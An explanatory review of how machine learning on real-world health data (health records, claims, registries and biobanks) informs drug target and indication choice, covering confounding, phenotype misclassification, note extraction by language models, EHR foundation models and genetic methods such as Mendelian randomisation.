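# Machine learning on health records for drug development: target choice, indication choice and the reliability of the results

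## What are real-world data, and which drug-development decisions do they inform?

Real-world data (RWD) are data on patients' health or care collected outside a conventional clinical trial. They come from hospital records, insurance claims, and registries of people with a given disease. Drug companies and academic researchers analyse these data, increasingly with machine learning (software that works out its rules from examples), to help choose a drug's target and its indication. The target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on, and the indication is the disease and patient group the drug is for. Developers also use RWD to plan trials, supply a comparison group where a trial has none, and look for side effects once doctors are prescribing the drug. A rough analysis can be enough to help a company choose among forty candidate diseases, but a regulator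 needs a more reliable one to decide whether patients should get the drug.

Real-world evidence (RWE) is a conclusion about a drug's use, benefits or risks drawn from analysing real-world data (RWD). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, distinguishes the two terms in *Real-World Data* (2024), its guidance for companies that want to use health records and insurance claims in their studies. For example, if an analysis of ten million insurance claims finds that one diabetes drug leads to fewer heart attacks than another, the claims are RWD and the finding is RWE, whether it is good or bad evidence.

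### What each source contains and lacks

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (Talukdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual contents: age and sex, visits, diagnosis and procedure codes, prescriptions, laboratory results, vital signs, images and clinicians' notes. *Applications of artificial intelligence in drug development using real-world data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that free text, such as these notes, holds over 80% of the clinical information in EHRs.

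EHRs have gaps because a clinic adds an entry only when the patient comes in. If a patient is treated for a heart attack at a different hospital, her usual hospital may have no record of it. Non-prescription drugs and workplace vaccinations often go unrecorded too. When a laboratory result is missing, the analyst may not know whether nobody ordered the test, the patient skipped it, or the result was lost when someone converted the file.

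An insurance claim is a bill. It carries codes for the diagnosis, the procedure and the drug because the insurer needs them to pay, but it usually leaves out test results and the doctor's reasoning. Unlike a single hospital's EHR, claims cover a patient's care across different hospitals and pharmacies for as long as the same insurer pays. In the United States, people often change insurer when they change jobs, which can cut the record short. The FDA also warns that a diagnosis code entered to justify a payment may describe the disease poorly.

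Registries come closer to research data because they collect the same items on each enrolled patient with a given disease or product, under a protocol fixed in advance, though nobody assigns the treatment. They have good data on the outcomes their founders cared about, but little on anything left off the form. In *How real-world data can inform drug development*, Jadhav (2026), who runs a company that sells such data, writes that a claim can show that a pharmacy filled a prescription, a clinician's note can show why the patient stopped taking the drug, and a registry can show how the disease progressed.

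A record-linked biobank stores blood or tissue, often with genetic data from the samples, and links each donor to a health record. This biological information makes biobanks the natural source for choosing drug targets, but they are also by far the smallest of the data sources. According to Talukdar and colleagues, the US research programme All of Us had enrolled about 848,000 people by April 2025 and held EHRs for about 470,000 of them, while Epic Cosmos, which pools ordinary records from hospitals that use Epic's software, covered 217 million patients in 2023. Even All of Us may include only a few people who have both a particular rare genetic variant and an uncommon disease.

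Researchers often join several data sources to fill gaps in patients' records. To link records, they may require an exact match on names, birth dates or identity numbers, or accept a partial match and estimate how likely it is to be right. A wrong match can put one person's heart attack in another person's record.

### From target to approval

Anagnostopoulos, Van Der Schaar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Real-World Data and Causal Machine Learning to Enhance Drug Development* that bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 13 years and costs $1 billion to $2.3 billion, and that about one candidate in 10,000 is approved. Talukdar and colleagues give 13 to 15 years and $2 billion to $3 billion, so these figures are rough. Since most candidates fail, a method that improves a developer's early choices even slightly is worth having.

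Development begins with discovery, when researchers pick a target and look for a molecule that acts on it. Biobanks linked to health records can help them choose the target. For example, if people born with a weak version of a protein have less heart disease, a drug that blocks the protein might help other people. Preclinical work in cells and animals follows. Chen and colleagues found no record-based studies at that stage, which is unsurprising because no patient has yet taken the molecule.

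The developer must also choose an indication, possibly more than once. For a new molecule, records can help show which diseases involve the target and how many patients have no good treatment. Records are more useful for a drug already on sale, because they include people who took it for one disease and show whether they later developed another. Finding a new indication for an existing drug is called repurposing. Researchers have proposed over 500 drugs for repurposing against Alzheimer's disease in the past decade, and Talukdar and colleagues report that only 4% of them were checked further in RWD.

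Trials in people then run in three phases, from small safety studies to large comparisons of the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Before opening a trial, a company wants to know how many patients meet its entry criteria and how often the outcome it plans to count occurs. The trial never fills if too few patients qualify, and it ends without an answer if the outcome is too rare. Health records are well suited to counting both. According to the *Reflection paper on use of real-world data in non-interventional studies* (2025) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA's counterpart in the European Union, studies of records have already supported the agency's assessments by measuring how common a disease is, describing standard care, and checking whether the patients in a study resemble those whom doctors treat in practice. Hospitals can also search their records for people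 to invite into a trial.

Some trials have no comparison group because the disease is very rare or withholding the drug would be hard to justify. The developer may then build an external control arm, a comparison group taken from outside the trial, often from EHRs. This requires far more from the records than counting patients does, because the developer must use the outside patients to estimate what would have happened to the trial's patients without the drug.

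The most established use of real-world data is monitoring the safety of drugs after approval. The FDA's public page *Real-World Evidence* describes a long history of using such evidence to monitor the safety of approved drugs and a more limited history of using it to support effectiveness. In the FDA's Sentinel system, analysts send a query to many separate databases and collect the results centrally. The European network DARWIN EU draws on about 40 data partners covering some 250 million patients, according to the trade journalist Russell in *Real-world evidence and AI*.

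Safety dominates the published machine-learning work as well. Chen and colleagues reviewed the literature up to mid-2020 and found 65 studies that applied AI to RWD for drug development. Of these, 55 aimed to detect adverse events (41 of them by processing text), eight concerned recruitment to trials and two concerned repurposing. The repurposing count is low partly because most of the many repurposing studies in EHRs used older statistical methods that the review did not count as AI. Target choice could not have appeared in the total because the reviewers searched only for the three applications they had found in earlier review articles. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes* (Dimitsaki, Natsiavas and Jaulent, 2024) still describes most AI work on drug safety as using free text, such as notes and social media, rather than coded data.

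### Predicting an outcome and estimating an effect

Most of these models predict patient outcomes. To build one, a researcher assembles a table with one row per patient. The columns hold what the record showed at some starting date, such as age, diagnoses, drugs and test results, and a last column holds what happened later, such as whether the patient died within a year. The software repeatedly predicts the outcome for each row, compares its prediction with the last column, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. If this works, the model can take a new patient with characteristics $x$ and return something close to $E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome $Y$ among patients with those characteristics.

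This procedure does not distinguish causes from signs. For example, a model could correctly learn that a prescription for home oxygen is a good predictor of death within the year, but withdrawing the oxygen would not prevent those deaths.

A drug developer usually wants to know instead how the outcome would change if these patients took the drug. EMA defines a study with a causal objective as one that compares an exposure with "what would have happened to the same individuals" without it, or under a different one. If $Y(1)$ is a patient's outcome with the drug and $Y(0)$ is the same patient's outcome without it, the average effect of the drug is $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$. No table can contain both $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the same patient, because each patient either took the drug or didn't.

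What a table does contain is the difference between people who took the drug ($A = 1$) and people who did not ($A = 0$). That difference splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A=1]}_{\text{effect on those treated}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=0]}_{\text{difference without the drug}}$$

Suppose a drug does nothing, and doctors give it to the sicker half of their patients, of whom 20% will die within the year, against 10% of the healthier half. The records will show ten more deaths per hundred among the treated. All ten belong to the last term. A predictive model trained on these records would reproduce the gap faithfully, and a million more records would only measure it more precisely. (This is confounding, distortion that arises when a cause of the outcome also influences who receives the drug.)

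If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, both groups have about the same mix of sicker and healthier patients. About 15% die in each group, and the difference is zero apart from chance. The coin flip removes the last term because it doesn't depend on anything about the patient. It balances both the characteristics doctors recorded and those they didn't, which analysing records cannot guarantee. This is why regulators treat randomised trials as the main evidence on whether a drug works.

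Trials have their own weaknesses. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues point out that chance can leave the groups unequal, that patients may drop out of one group faster than the other, and that high-risk patients are often not enrolled. A trial's result can therefore be sound but apply to a population rather different from the one that will take the drug.

Causal machine learning is an attempt to estimate a drug's effect from health records. Typically it compares treated patients with untreated ones who had a similar propensity score, which is the estimated probability of receiving the drug given what is in the record, or it models each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Sanofi and the consultancy QuantumBlack, see great promise in this approach. It can succeed only to the extent that the record contains the factors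 that led to the prescription. Much of the field has not attempted it. Chen and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed used machine learning to predict or classify, and often put too much weight on a model's accuracy. An earlier systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacoepidemiology*, sorts machine-learning studies by purpose, and the categories include predicting response, dose, adverse reactions and drug consumption. Another category is predicting the propensity score, which is a step towards estimating an effect.

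Some decisions need only a prediction. A team can estimate how many patients in a planned trial will have a stroke without knowing what causes strokes. But choosing an indication or using an external control arm requires answering a causal question.

### Deciding what to test and proving that it works

A developer can use a result from health records to decide what to test next, or can submit it to a regulator as proof. The analysis may look identical in both cases, but different people bear the consequences of a mistake. Companies build external control arms, for example, both to decide for themselves whether to continue with a drug and to submit to regulators.

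In a hypothetical exploratory case, a trial costs $50 million and a successful drug would be worth $1 billion, so the trial is a reasonable bet if the chance of success exceeds 5%. A signal from health records that raises a candidate's chance from 3% to 8% should therefore change the company's decision, even though the candidate would still have a 92% chance of failing. A false lead wastes money, years of work and the efforts of trial volunteers. A false negative may do more harm, and it is harder to notice because an untested drug produces no trial results to learn from.

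Under the European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), AI in drug discovery can count as having low regulatory impact if poor performance "only affects the developer". Stricter principles apply once the results form part of the evidence for review. Exploratory models can still affect patient safety, and the agency asks for more careful testing of those that do, such as models that shape the first study of a drug in humans.

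At the other end, the FDA approved the transplant drug tacrolimus in 2021 for preventing rejection of transplanted lungs. As Jadhav recounts, it relied on an observational registry study, with randomised trials in other transplants as confirmation. If the FDA's conclusion had been wrong, no later trial would have caught the error before it reached patients. When an approval is wrong, people take a drug that does not help or does harm, and some of them give up a better treatment for it. Other studies cannot be counted on to catch the mistake. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. That count is not specific to RWD, but it suggests that there may be little other evidence to fall back on.

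How accurate the data must be also depends on the study's purpose. The FDA accepts that some misclassification of patients may be tolerable in a search for safety signals, but it wants errors in the key variables kept to a minimum in a study designed to measure a drug's effect.

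## How are health records turned into data a model can use, and what errors enter?

Before a model can use health records, an analyst has to turn them into a table with one row per patient, in which every column has one meaning and a known date. This involves linking each patient's records from different sources, translating local codes into standard ones, deciding who has which disease, extracting other facts from the notes, and working out when each event happened. A mistake at any step can change a study's conclusion about a drug, however good the later statistics are.

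### Linking records and translating codes

Linking records is difficult even within one institution. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's data dictionary, which lists more than 150 tables and 2,000 fields for the basic EHR alone. The same patient, visit or event can appear in several tables in different forms. For example, an analyst checking when a patient started a drug may find one date for the doctor's order and another for the first dose, and some patients with an order never got a dose.

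Hospitals also use different codes for the same thing. Each hospital can translate its data into a common data model, a shared set of tables and codes such as OMOP, so that researchers can run the same program at all of them. Li and colleagues credit OMOP with removing much of the variation between hospitals, but the translation may leave out a data source that a study needs, or lose clinical detail.

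A program can run without failing and still select the wrong patients. Li and colleagues asked AI systems to build the patient groups for 24 study protocols, twice each, in a synthetic database of 1,024 tables. An adapted version of an earlier system, HealthFlow, produced programs that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one gave entirely correct results. Another 23 returned an empty group, which an analyst would notice. The other 17 returned a full set of readable tables that contained errors. The researchers' own system, which supplies the hospital's rules for choosing tables and dates at the step that needs them, got 44 of 48 right.

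Many of the facts a study needs are missing from the coded fields. Hou, in *Generate Analysis-Ready Data for Real-world Evidence*, cites an assessment of 220 randomised trials in which 187 (85%) were judged impossible to replicate from EHRs, because the codes did not adequately capture the entry criteria, the treatment, the indication or the main outcome. The assessment did not cover notes and images, and Hou recommends using both.

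### Deciding who has the disease

A phenotype algorithm is a rule or model for deciding from the record whether a patient has a given condition or outcome. A single diagnosis code is weak evidence because a doctor may enter it while checking for a condition the patient turns out not to have. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, therefore count a patient as having asthma only if the code appears at two outpatient visits or at one emergency or inpatient visit. Other phenotype algorithms are machine-learning models that weigh many codes, drugs and phrases.

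Two numbers describe an algorithm's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease that it leaves unflagged. If the true risk is $p$, the risk that appears in the analysis table is

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack from 1% to 0.5%, and the algorithm that identifies heart attacks in health records has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 untreated patients, 1,000 have a heart attack. The algorithm flags 800 of them, plus 990 of the 99,000 patients who had none, so the recorded risk is 1.79%. Among 100,000 treated patients, it flags 400 of the 500 who had a heart attack and 995 who did not, so the recorded risk is 1.40%. The recorded risk ratio is therefore 0.78 instead of 0.5, and a drug that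 prevents half of all heart attacks appears to prevent about a fifth.

This algorithm classifies 98.8% of the untreated patients correctly, but only about 45% of those it flags had a heart attack. People without a heart attack outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces more false cases than true ones. Missed cases distort the risk ratio much less. If specificity were perfect, the recorded risks would be 0.8% and 0.4%, and their ratio would be correct.

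| Errors in the algorithm | Recorded risk, untreated | Recorded risk, treated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.50 |
| 80% sensitivity, 100% specificity | 0.80% | 0.40% | 0.50 |
| 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1.79% | 1.40% | 0.78 |
| The same, but 98% specificity in treated patients | 1.79% | 2.39% | 1.34 |

*Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* reports that when algorithms using insurance claims detected more than 90% of cases of cancer recurrence or progression, at most about half of the patients they flagged were true cases. One reason for these false positives is that an algorithm can misclassify a change of treatment as a sign that the cancer has grown. Genetic studies that rely on machine-predicted diagnoses are subject to the same kind of error.

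When errors are equally common in both groups, as in the first three rows of the table, they tend to make a drug's effect look smaller than it is. When errors are more common in one group, they can make a helpful drug look harmful, as in the last row. Patients on a new drug often come in for extra check-ups, and each visit is another chance for someone to enter a mistaken code. If that raises the false-positive rate among treated patients from 1% to 2%, the drug that halves the risk of a heart attack appears to raise it by a third. Conversely, if the false-positive rate is 0.5% among treated patients and 1% among the rest, a drug that does nothing appears to cut the risk by 28%.

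In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) studied 1,026 patients taking immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. They asked whether patients who already had an autoimmune disease were at greater risk of such reactions. With phenotype algorithms alone, the hazard ratio (the rate of reactions in one group divided by the rate in the other) was 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09). After experts reviewed every chart, it was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), so a doctor who relied on the first figure might have withheld a useful cancer drug.

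The errors in the two labels were probably linked, because unrelated errors would usually have pulled the ratio towards 1. For instance, an algorithm might count a flare of an old autoimmune disease as a new reaction to the drug.

### Extracting facts from notes

Whether a cancer has progressed is often the main outcome in a drug study, and it is usually recorded in the patient's notes. Companies such as Flatiron Health, which builds research data from cancer records, have long employed trained people called abstractors to find it. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) compared a language model with Flatiron's abstractors across 14 cancers. The model's accuracy approached that of the abstractors. Estimates of progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer growing, were nearly identical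 whether the progression dates came from the model or the abstractors. This is encouraging, but the company was testing its own product, and its public summary does not give the size of the difference between the estimates.

Borfitz (2025) reports in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* that the model was weaker in endometrial cancer, melanoma and hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, because it confused the tests that first establish advanced disease with evidence of later growth. In a separate check on breast cancer diagnoses, a model missed more cases among patients aged 75 and over. If one treatment group is older than the other, the error will therefore differ between the groups.

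*Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures but no survival estimate. In the researchers' system, SCRIBE, a language model reads each note separately and copies out any evidence that the cancer has returned. The same model then reads the assembled timeline and resolves contradictions. The researchers tested SCRIBE against registry data on 2,065 patients from eight hospitals and report 95.3% sensitivity and 85.9% specificity. In the full group, its dates were wrong by 0.67 months on average, compared with 1.30 months without the second reading.

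A specificity of 86% would be far too low for detecting a rare side effect, but lung cancer recurrence is common. If 30 of every 100 patients have a recurrence, SCRIBE would correctly flag about 29 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70.

The registry also contained errors. Hoelzle and colleagues re-examined 134 apparent false positives, consulting a radiologist on the harder ones, and found that 47.8% were real recurrences missing from the registry. If they had treated the registry as correct, they would have counted all of these as model errors. Flatiron avoids this problem by comparing both the model and its abstractors with a third set of answers, which other people collect separately. SCRIBE's genuine errors were rarely recurrences that had never happened, and were more often events assigned to the wrong date.

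Language models do better when the text states a fact plainly than when they have to make a judgement. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with human readers on 300 German radiology reports. The models were about as good as the human readers at identifying which organs a cancer had spread to, but worse at classifying how it had responded to treatment, which is usually what a drug developer cares about most.

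### Dating events

One event can have several dates. *Information Set Emulation* (Fujita and Hattori, 2026) distinguishes between when an event happened, when it was measured, when it was entered in the record, and when it became available to the doctor choosing the treatment. Suppose a nurse takes blood on Monday morning, the doctor prescribes a drug that afternoon, and the laboratory reports the result on Tuesday. The result describes the patient before treatment, but it cannot have influenced the prescription. An analyst who knows only Monday's date could easily mistake it for one of the doctor's reasons.

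Such a mistake can also give a prediction model an unfair advantage, because the model receives a result that nobody had at the time. Nagarathnam and colleagues avoid this by entering the blood sample and its result as separate events. Deaths are harder to place in time because the database stores only the day. They put each death at the last instant of that day, although hospital staff sometimes enter other events even later. When a patient dies outside the hospital, the date may be imprecise because the hospital learns of the death late.

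### What a missing entry means

Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so patients who have a result differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 look ill. Poor kidney function affects 30% of the ill-looking patients and 5% of the rest, for a true rate of 10%. Doctors test 80% of the ill-looking patients and 10% of the others, and find 52 cases among 240 tests. An analyst who uses only the tested patients will estimate the rate at 22%, while one who assumes that untested patients are normal will estimate it at 5%.

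A common remedy is to add a column for whether anyone ordered the test. This often improves predictions, because an order suggests that the doctor was concerned. But a model that relies on this column has partly learned one hospital's testing habits and may fail at a hospital that tests everybody. Fujita and Hattori give the same warning about the number of visits and the density of notes, which may measure how closely staff watched a patient rather than how ill the patient was. If a new drug requires monthly blood tests, a high number of tests may mean only that the patient is taking the drug.

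In their usual clinic's records, patients who get care elsewhere can look healthier than they are. Borfitz mentions older cancer patients who spend the winter in Florida and see another doctor there. Nagarathnam and colleagues note that electronic health records reliably capture deaths inside a hospital but may miss deaths at home, so a patient who died and a patient who moved away can have identical records. If patients on one drug are more likely to die at home, that drug will look safer than it is.

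### Models of whole patient histories

An EHR foundation model learns to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Researchers turn each history into a sequence of tokens. Each token is an entry from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis, a test result within a certain range, or a gap of six months. The model receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that came next more probable.

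The finished model can answer many questions without separate training for each. To estimate someone's risk of dying within a month, researchers can have it generate 60 possible continuations of that person's history. If the person dies within the month in six of them, the estimated risk is 10%.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M, a model with 2.2 million parameters, on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a volunteer study linked to health records. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, age, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who develops the disease than to a random person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores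 1.

Delphi-2M scored an average of 0.76 when predicting the next diagnosis and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. The same model, unchanged, scored 0.67 on the records of 1.93 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. It matched several established scores for single diseases, but one blood test predicted diabetes better. When it simulated people's future diagnoses from age 60, about 17% of those for the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

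Delphi-2M also learned patterns in which data were missing. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records and participants' own reports, but doesn't have every source for every person. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who had some other hospital entry. Part of this gap is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations the model learned are artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data.

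Larger models have followed Delphi-2M. *TWICE* (2026) describes DT-Transformer, which adapts Delphi-2M's design to the records of 1.7 million patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. In 2026, Nagarathnam and colleagues released Curiosity-0826-4B, which has 4.3 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as Delphi-2M. They trained it on the records of 172 million patients from Epic Cosmos and kept another 19 million patients for testing. The patient histories include laboratory results, drugs, procedures and vital signs.

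Curiosity-0826-4B predicted recorded deaths with an AUC that ranged from 0.82 for hospice patients to 0.94 for hospital inpatients, both over 30 days. Its AUC for hospital readmission within 30 days was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for its smaller predecessor. Its errors in predicting laboratory values were 18% to 46% lower than the predecessor's, but it also had finer-grained test data, so size may not be the reason. It did slightly worse than the predecessor at predicting new cases of asthma. The researchers also had to discard simulated histories that grew too long before reaching the end of the period, and these came disproportionately from patients with dense records.

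Some researchers add a drug to a patient's history and see what the model generates next. Whether the output captures the drug's effect needs separate validation, and the Delphi-2M and Curiosity-0826-4B papers both warn against interpreting their models' predictions causally.

### Correcting errors with a hand-checked sample

An analyst who knows a phenotype algorithm's sensitivity and specificity can solve the earlier formula for the true risk:

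$$p = \frac{p_{\text{recorded}} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the heart attack example, this correction turns 1.79% and 1.40% back into 1% and 0.5%. But when the outcome is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can distort the result. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 98.8% when it is really 99%, the corrected risks are 0.75% and 0.25%, and their ratio is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

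Prediction-powered inference uses hand-checked charts directly, without assuming fixed error rates. Suppose an algorithm has labelled 50,000 patients, and experts review a random 500 charts and find a drug reaction in 9%. The algorithm flags 13% of those 500 but only 12% of everyone else. By chance, then, the sample probably contains slightly too many patients with reactions, and 9% is a little high. The method adjusts for this:

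$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{9\%}_{\text{experts, sample}} - \; W \times (\underbrace{13\%}_{\text{algorithm, sample}} - \underbrace{12\%}_{\text{algorithm, the rest}})$$

The weight $W$ depends on how closely the algorithm's labels track the experts'. If $W$ is 0.7, the estimate is 8.3%. If the algorithm's labels are useless, $W$ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the experts' 9%. If they are very good, the estimate is almost as precise as one from a review of all 50,000 charts. An algorithm that consistently flags too many people does not bias the estimate, because the excess appears in both of its figures and cancels.

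Xie and colleagues extended the method to hazard ratios, allowing for errors in both the outcome and a patient characteristic. Experts had already labeled the charts of all 1,026 cancer patients in the study, so the researchers tested the method by hiding some of the labels. Its estimates closely matched those from the full set of labels and were more precise than estimates from the remaining labels alone.

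The charts that experts review must be a random sample, or the analyst must know what determined which charts were reviewed and adjust for it. The method's confidence intervals may be unreliable when few charts are available. Experts also cannot find an event that nobody entered in the chart.

Researchers who buy data often cannot do any of this, because the vendor supplies the AI-extracted variables but not the checked charts. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) gives a way to correct hazard ratios using only summary figures on accuracy, and specifies which figures a vendor should report.

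### Checking what an AI-derived feature represents

Using an accurate feature can still bias an analysis. Suppose a language model reads a discharge summary and correctly labels a patient as frail, but the label doesn't show whether the frailty began before or after treatment. If the patient was frail before treatment, the analyst should adjust for frailty when comparing treated and untreated patients. If the treatment caused the frailty, adjusting for it would hide some of the drug's harm.

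Fujita and Hattori propose that every AI-derived feature come with a certificate recording the source passage, the four dates described above, the model version, the feature's proposed role in the analysis, and any remaining doubt. Analysts would first fix the design of the trial they were trying to imitate, then fill in the certificate, and only then estimate any effect. They would exclude from the main estimate any feature that might reflect the treatment or the outcome, but would still use it to calculate a range of estimates under the different roles it might have.

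Half the width of that range is called the information radius. If the possible answers run from three deaths prevented per 100 patients to one death caused, the radius is two deaths per 100. The best single answer is one death prevented per 100, but it could be wrong by up to two in either direction, even with data from unlimited patients. Only better evidence about the features, such as a dated note showing that the patient was frail before treatment, can narrow the range.

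This is a sensible approach, though Fujita and Hattori have so far tried it only on synthetic data. The radius depends on which possibilities the analysts consider, so a team that overlooks one will report a range that is too narrow. Strict exclusion can also make the comparison between the groups less fair, for instance when doctors actually chose the treatment because a patient was frail and the main estimate leaves frailty out.

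## How do health records help to choose a drug target?

Health records rarely reveal a drug target on their own, because hospitals measure very few of the molecules a drug could act on. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, while routine blood tests cover a few dozen substances. Even when a record includes the right protein, its level can be misleading. A protein that is high in people with heart disease might cause the disease, or the damaged heart might release it, or smoking might both raise the protein and harm the heart.

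Srivastava argues in *How real-world data is accelerating drug discovery* that detailed registries can still help to test a target. For example, if patients improve on a drug prescribed outside its approved uses, the drug's target may matter in their disease. Srivastava runs a health data company. Such patterns can also be confounded, like any other comparison of treated and untreated patients.

Genetic data help because inherited variants (places where DNA differs from person to person) are fixed at conception, so smoking and illness cannot change them. A variant that weakens a protein acts somewhat like a drug that blocks it, but doctors do not choose who carries the variant. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene almost at random, so carriers and non-carriers of similar ancestry should have much the same diets, incomes and medical care. If the biobank links each person's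 DNA to a health record, researchers can see which group became ill more often.

The best-known target found this way is PCSK9, a protein that makes liver cells destroy the receptors that clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* recounts that people with certain rare mutations in the PCSK9 gene had extremely low LDL and far less coronary artery disease. Companies therefore developed drugs that block PCSK9, and regulators have approved several.

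### Genome-wide association studies

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests millions of variants, one at a time, for a link with a disease. Researchers use health records to sort participants into cases and controls, then check whether each variant is more common among the cases. If 33% of cases and 30% of controls carry a variant, the odds ratio is (0.33/0.67) ÷ (0.30/0.70), or about 1.15. With so many tests, some variants will appear linked to the disease by chance, so researchers usually require a p-value below 0.00000005.

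The comparison assumes that cases and controls have similar ancestry. If a hospital's patients with a disease come mainly from one ancestral group, any variant that is common in that group can look like a cause. Researchers adjust for broad patterns in each person's DNA that reflect ancestry, which removes most of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

A GWAS also identifies only a stretch of DNA, not the gene responsible. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a harmless variant can show the same association as the harmful one beside it. Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* that around 90% of the associated variants lie outside the DNA that encodes proteins. Many of these probably regulate a gene, but not necessarily the closest one.

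A weak genetic association can still point to a good drug target. In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) describe a common variant near PCSK9 that changes the odds of coronary artery disease by only about 7%. A drug can block far more of the protein than this variant does. They also found that drugs that activate the GLP-1 receptor, now among the most successful in metabolic medicine, had GWAS support only from modest associations in the records and DNA of US veterans.

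### Phenome-wide association studies

A phenome-wide association study (PheWAS) starts with one variant and tests it against every disease in the records. *The genetics of cannabis lifetime use* tested a score that combined many variants, but the procedure for a single variant is the same. Researchers at the Mass General Brigham Biobank converted hospital diagnosis codes for 30,701 people into 1,711 disease categories, counting a code only if it appeared at least twice.

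If a variant mimics the effect of a planned drug, a PheWAS can suggest which other diseases the drug might treat and what harm it might do. For example, one variant in the gene APOE raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the risk of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. A drug that reversed the variant's effect throughout the body might therefore protect the brain but harm the eye.

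Tsepilov and colleagues found that 64% of disease-linked genes were associated with more than one disease. Trials that sponsors stopped over safety more often targeted genes linked to many diseases.

This use of a PheWAS assumes that the variant and the drug change the same protein in the same direction. Even if they do, the variant makes a small change in every tissue from before birth, while the drug makes a large change that starts later, for example at age 60. A PheWAS that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the drug is safe, because the biobank may hold too few cases of the disease in question and the drug may harm people by acting on some other protein.

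### Mendelian randomisation

Mendelian randomisation uses variants to estimate how much a change in some factor, such as LDL cholesterol, alters the risk of disease. Researchers divide the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the factor:

$$\text{effect of the factor on disease} = \frac{\text{effect of the variant on disease}}{\text{effect of the variant on the factor}}$$

Suppose each copy of a PCSK9 variant lowers LDL by 0.3 mmol/L and the log odds of heart disease by 0.15. The log odds then fall by 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 per mmol/L, so lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L would multiply the odds of heart disease by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, a reduction of 39%.

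The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the variant affects LDL, which is easy to check. The second is that no other factor, such as ancestry, influences both who carries the variant and who gets heart disease. The third is that the variant affects heart disease only through LDL, which nobody can fully verify. If the variant also lowered blood pressure, the calculation would overstate the benefit of lowering LDL.

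Researchers can reduce the last problem by using variants in or near the gene for the target protein. If such a variant protects the heart by an unexpected route, a drug that acts on the same protein may well do so too. The size of the drug's benefit remains uncertain, because a variant lowers LDL for a lifetime and a few years of treatment may achieve less.

### Do genetically supported targets succeed more often?

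Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, used a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000. They extracted 29,476 pairs of a target and an indication, such as PCSK9 and high cholesterol, and compared them with 81,939 links between genes and diseases or other traits. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene had a link to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3% of pairs. They then calculated

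$$\text{relative success} = \frac{\text{share of supported pairs that succeeded}}{\text{share of unsupported pairs that succeeded}}$$

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of trials to the market as those without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the support came from a disease caused by a single gene, where there is little doubt about which gene is responsible. Genetic support helped most in the second and third phases, when companies find out whether a drug works, as one would expect if genetics identifies real causes of disease. If 10% of unsupported programmes succeeded, 26% of supported ones would, and nearly three quarters of supported programmes would still fail.

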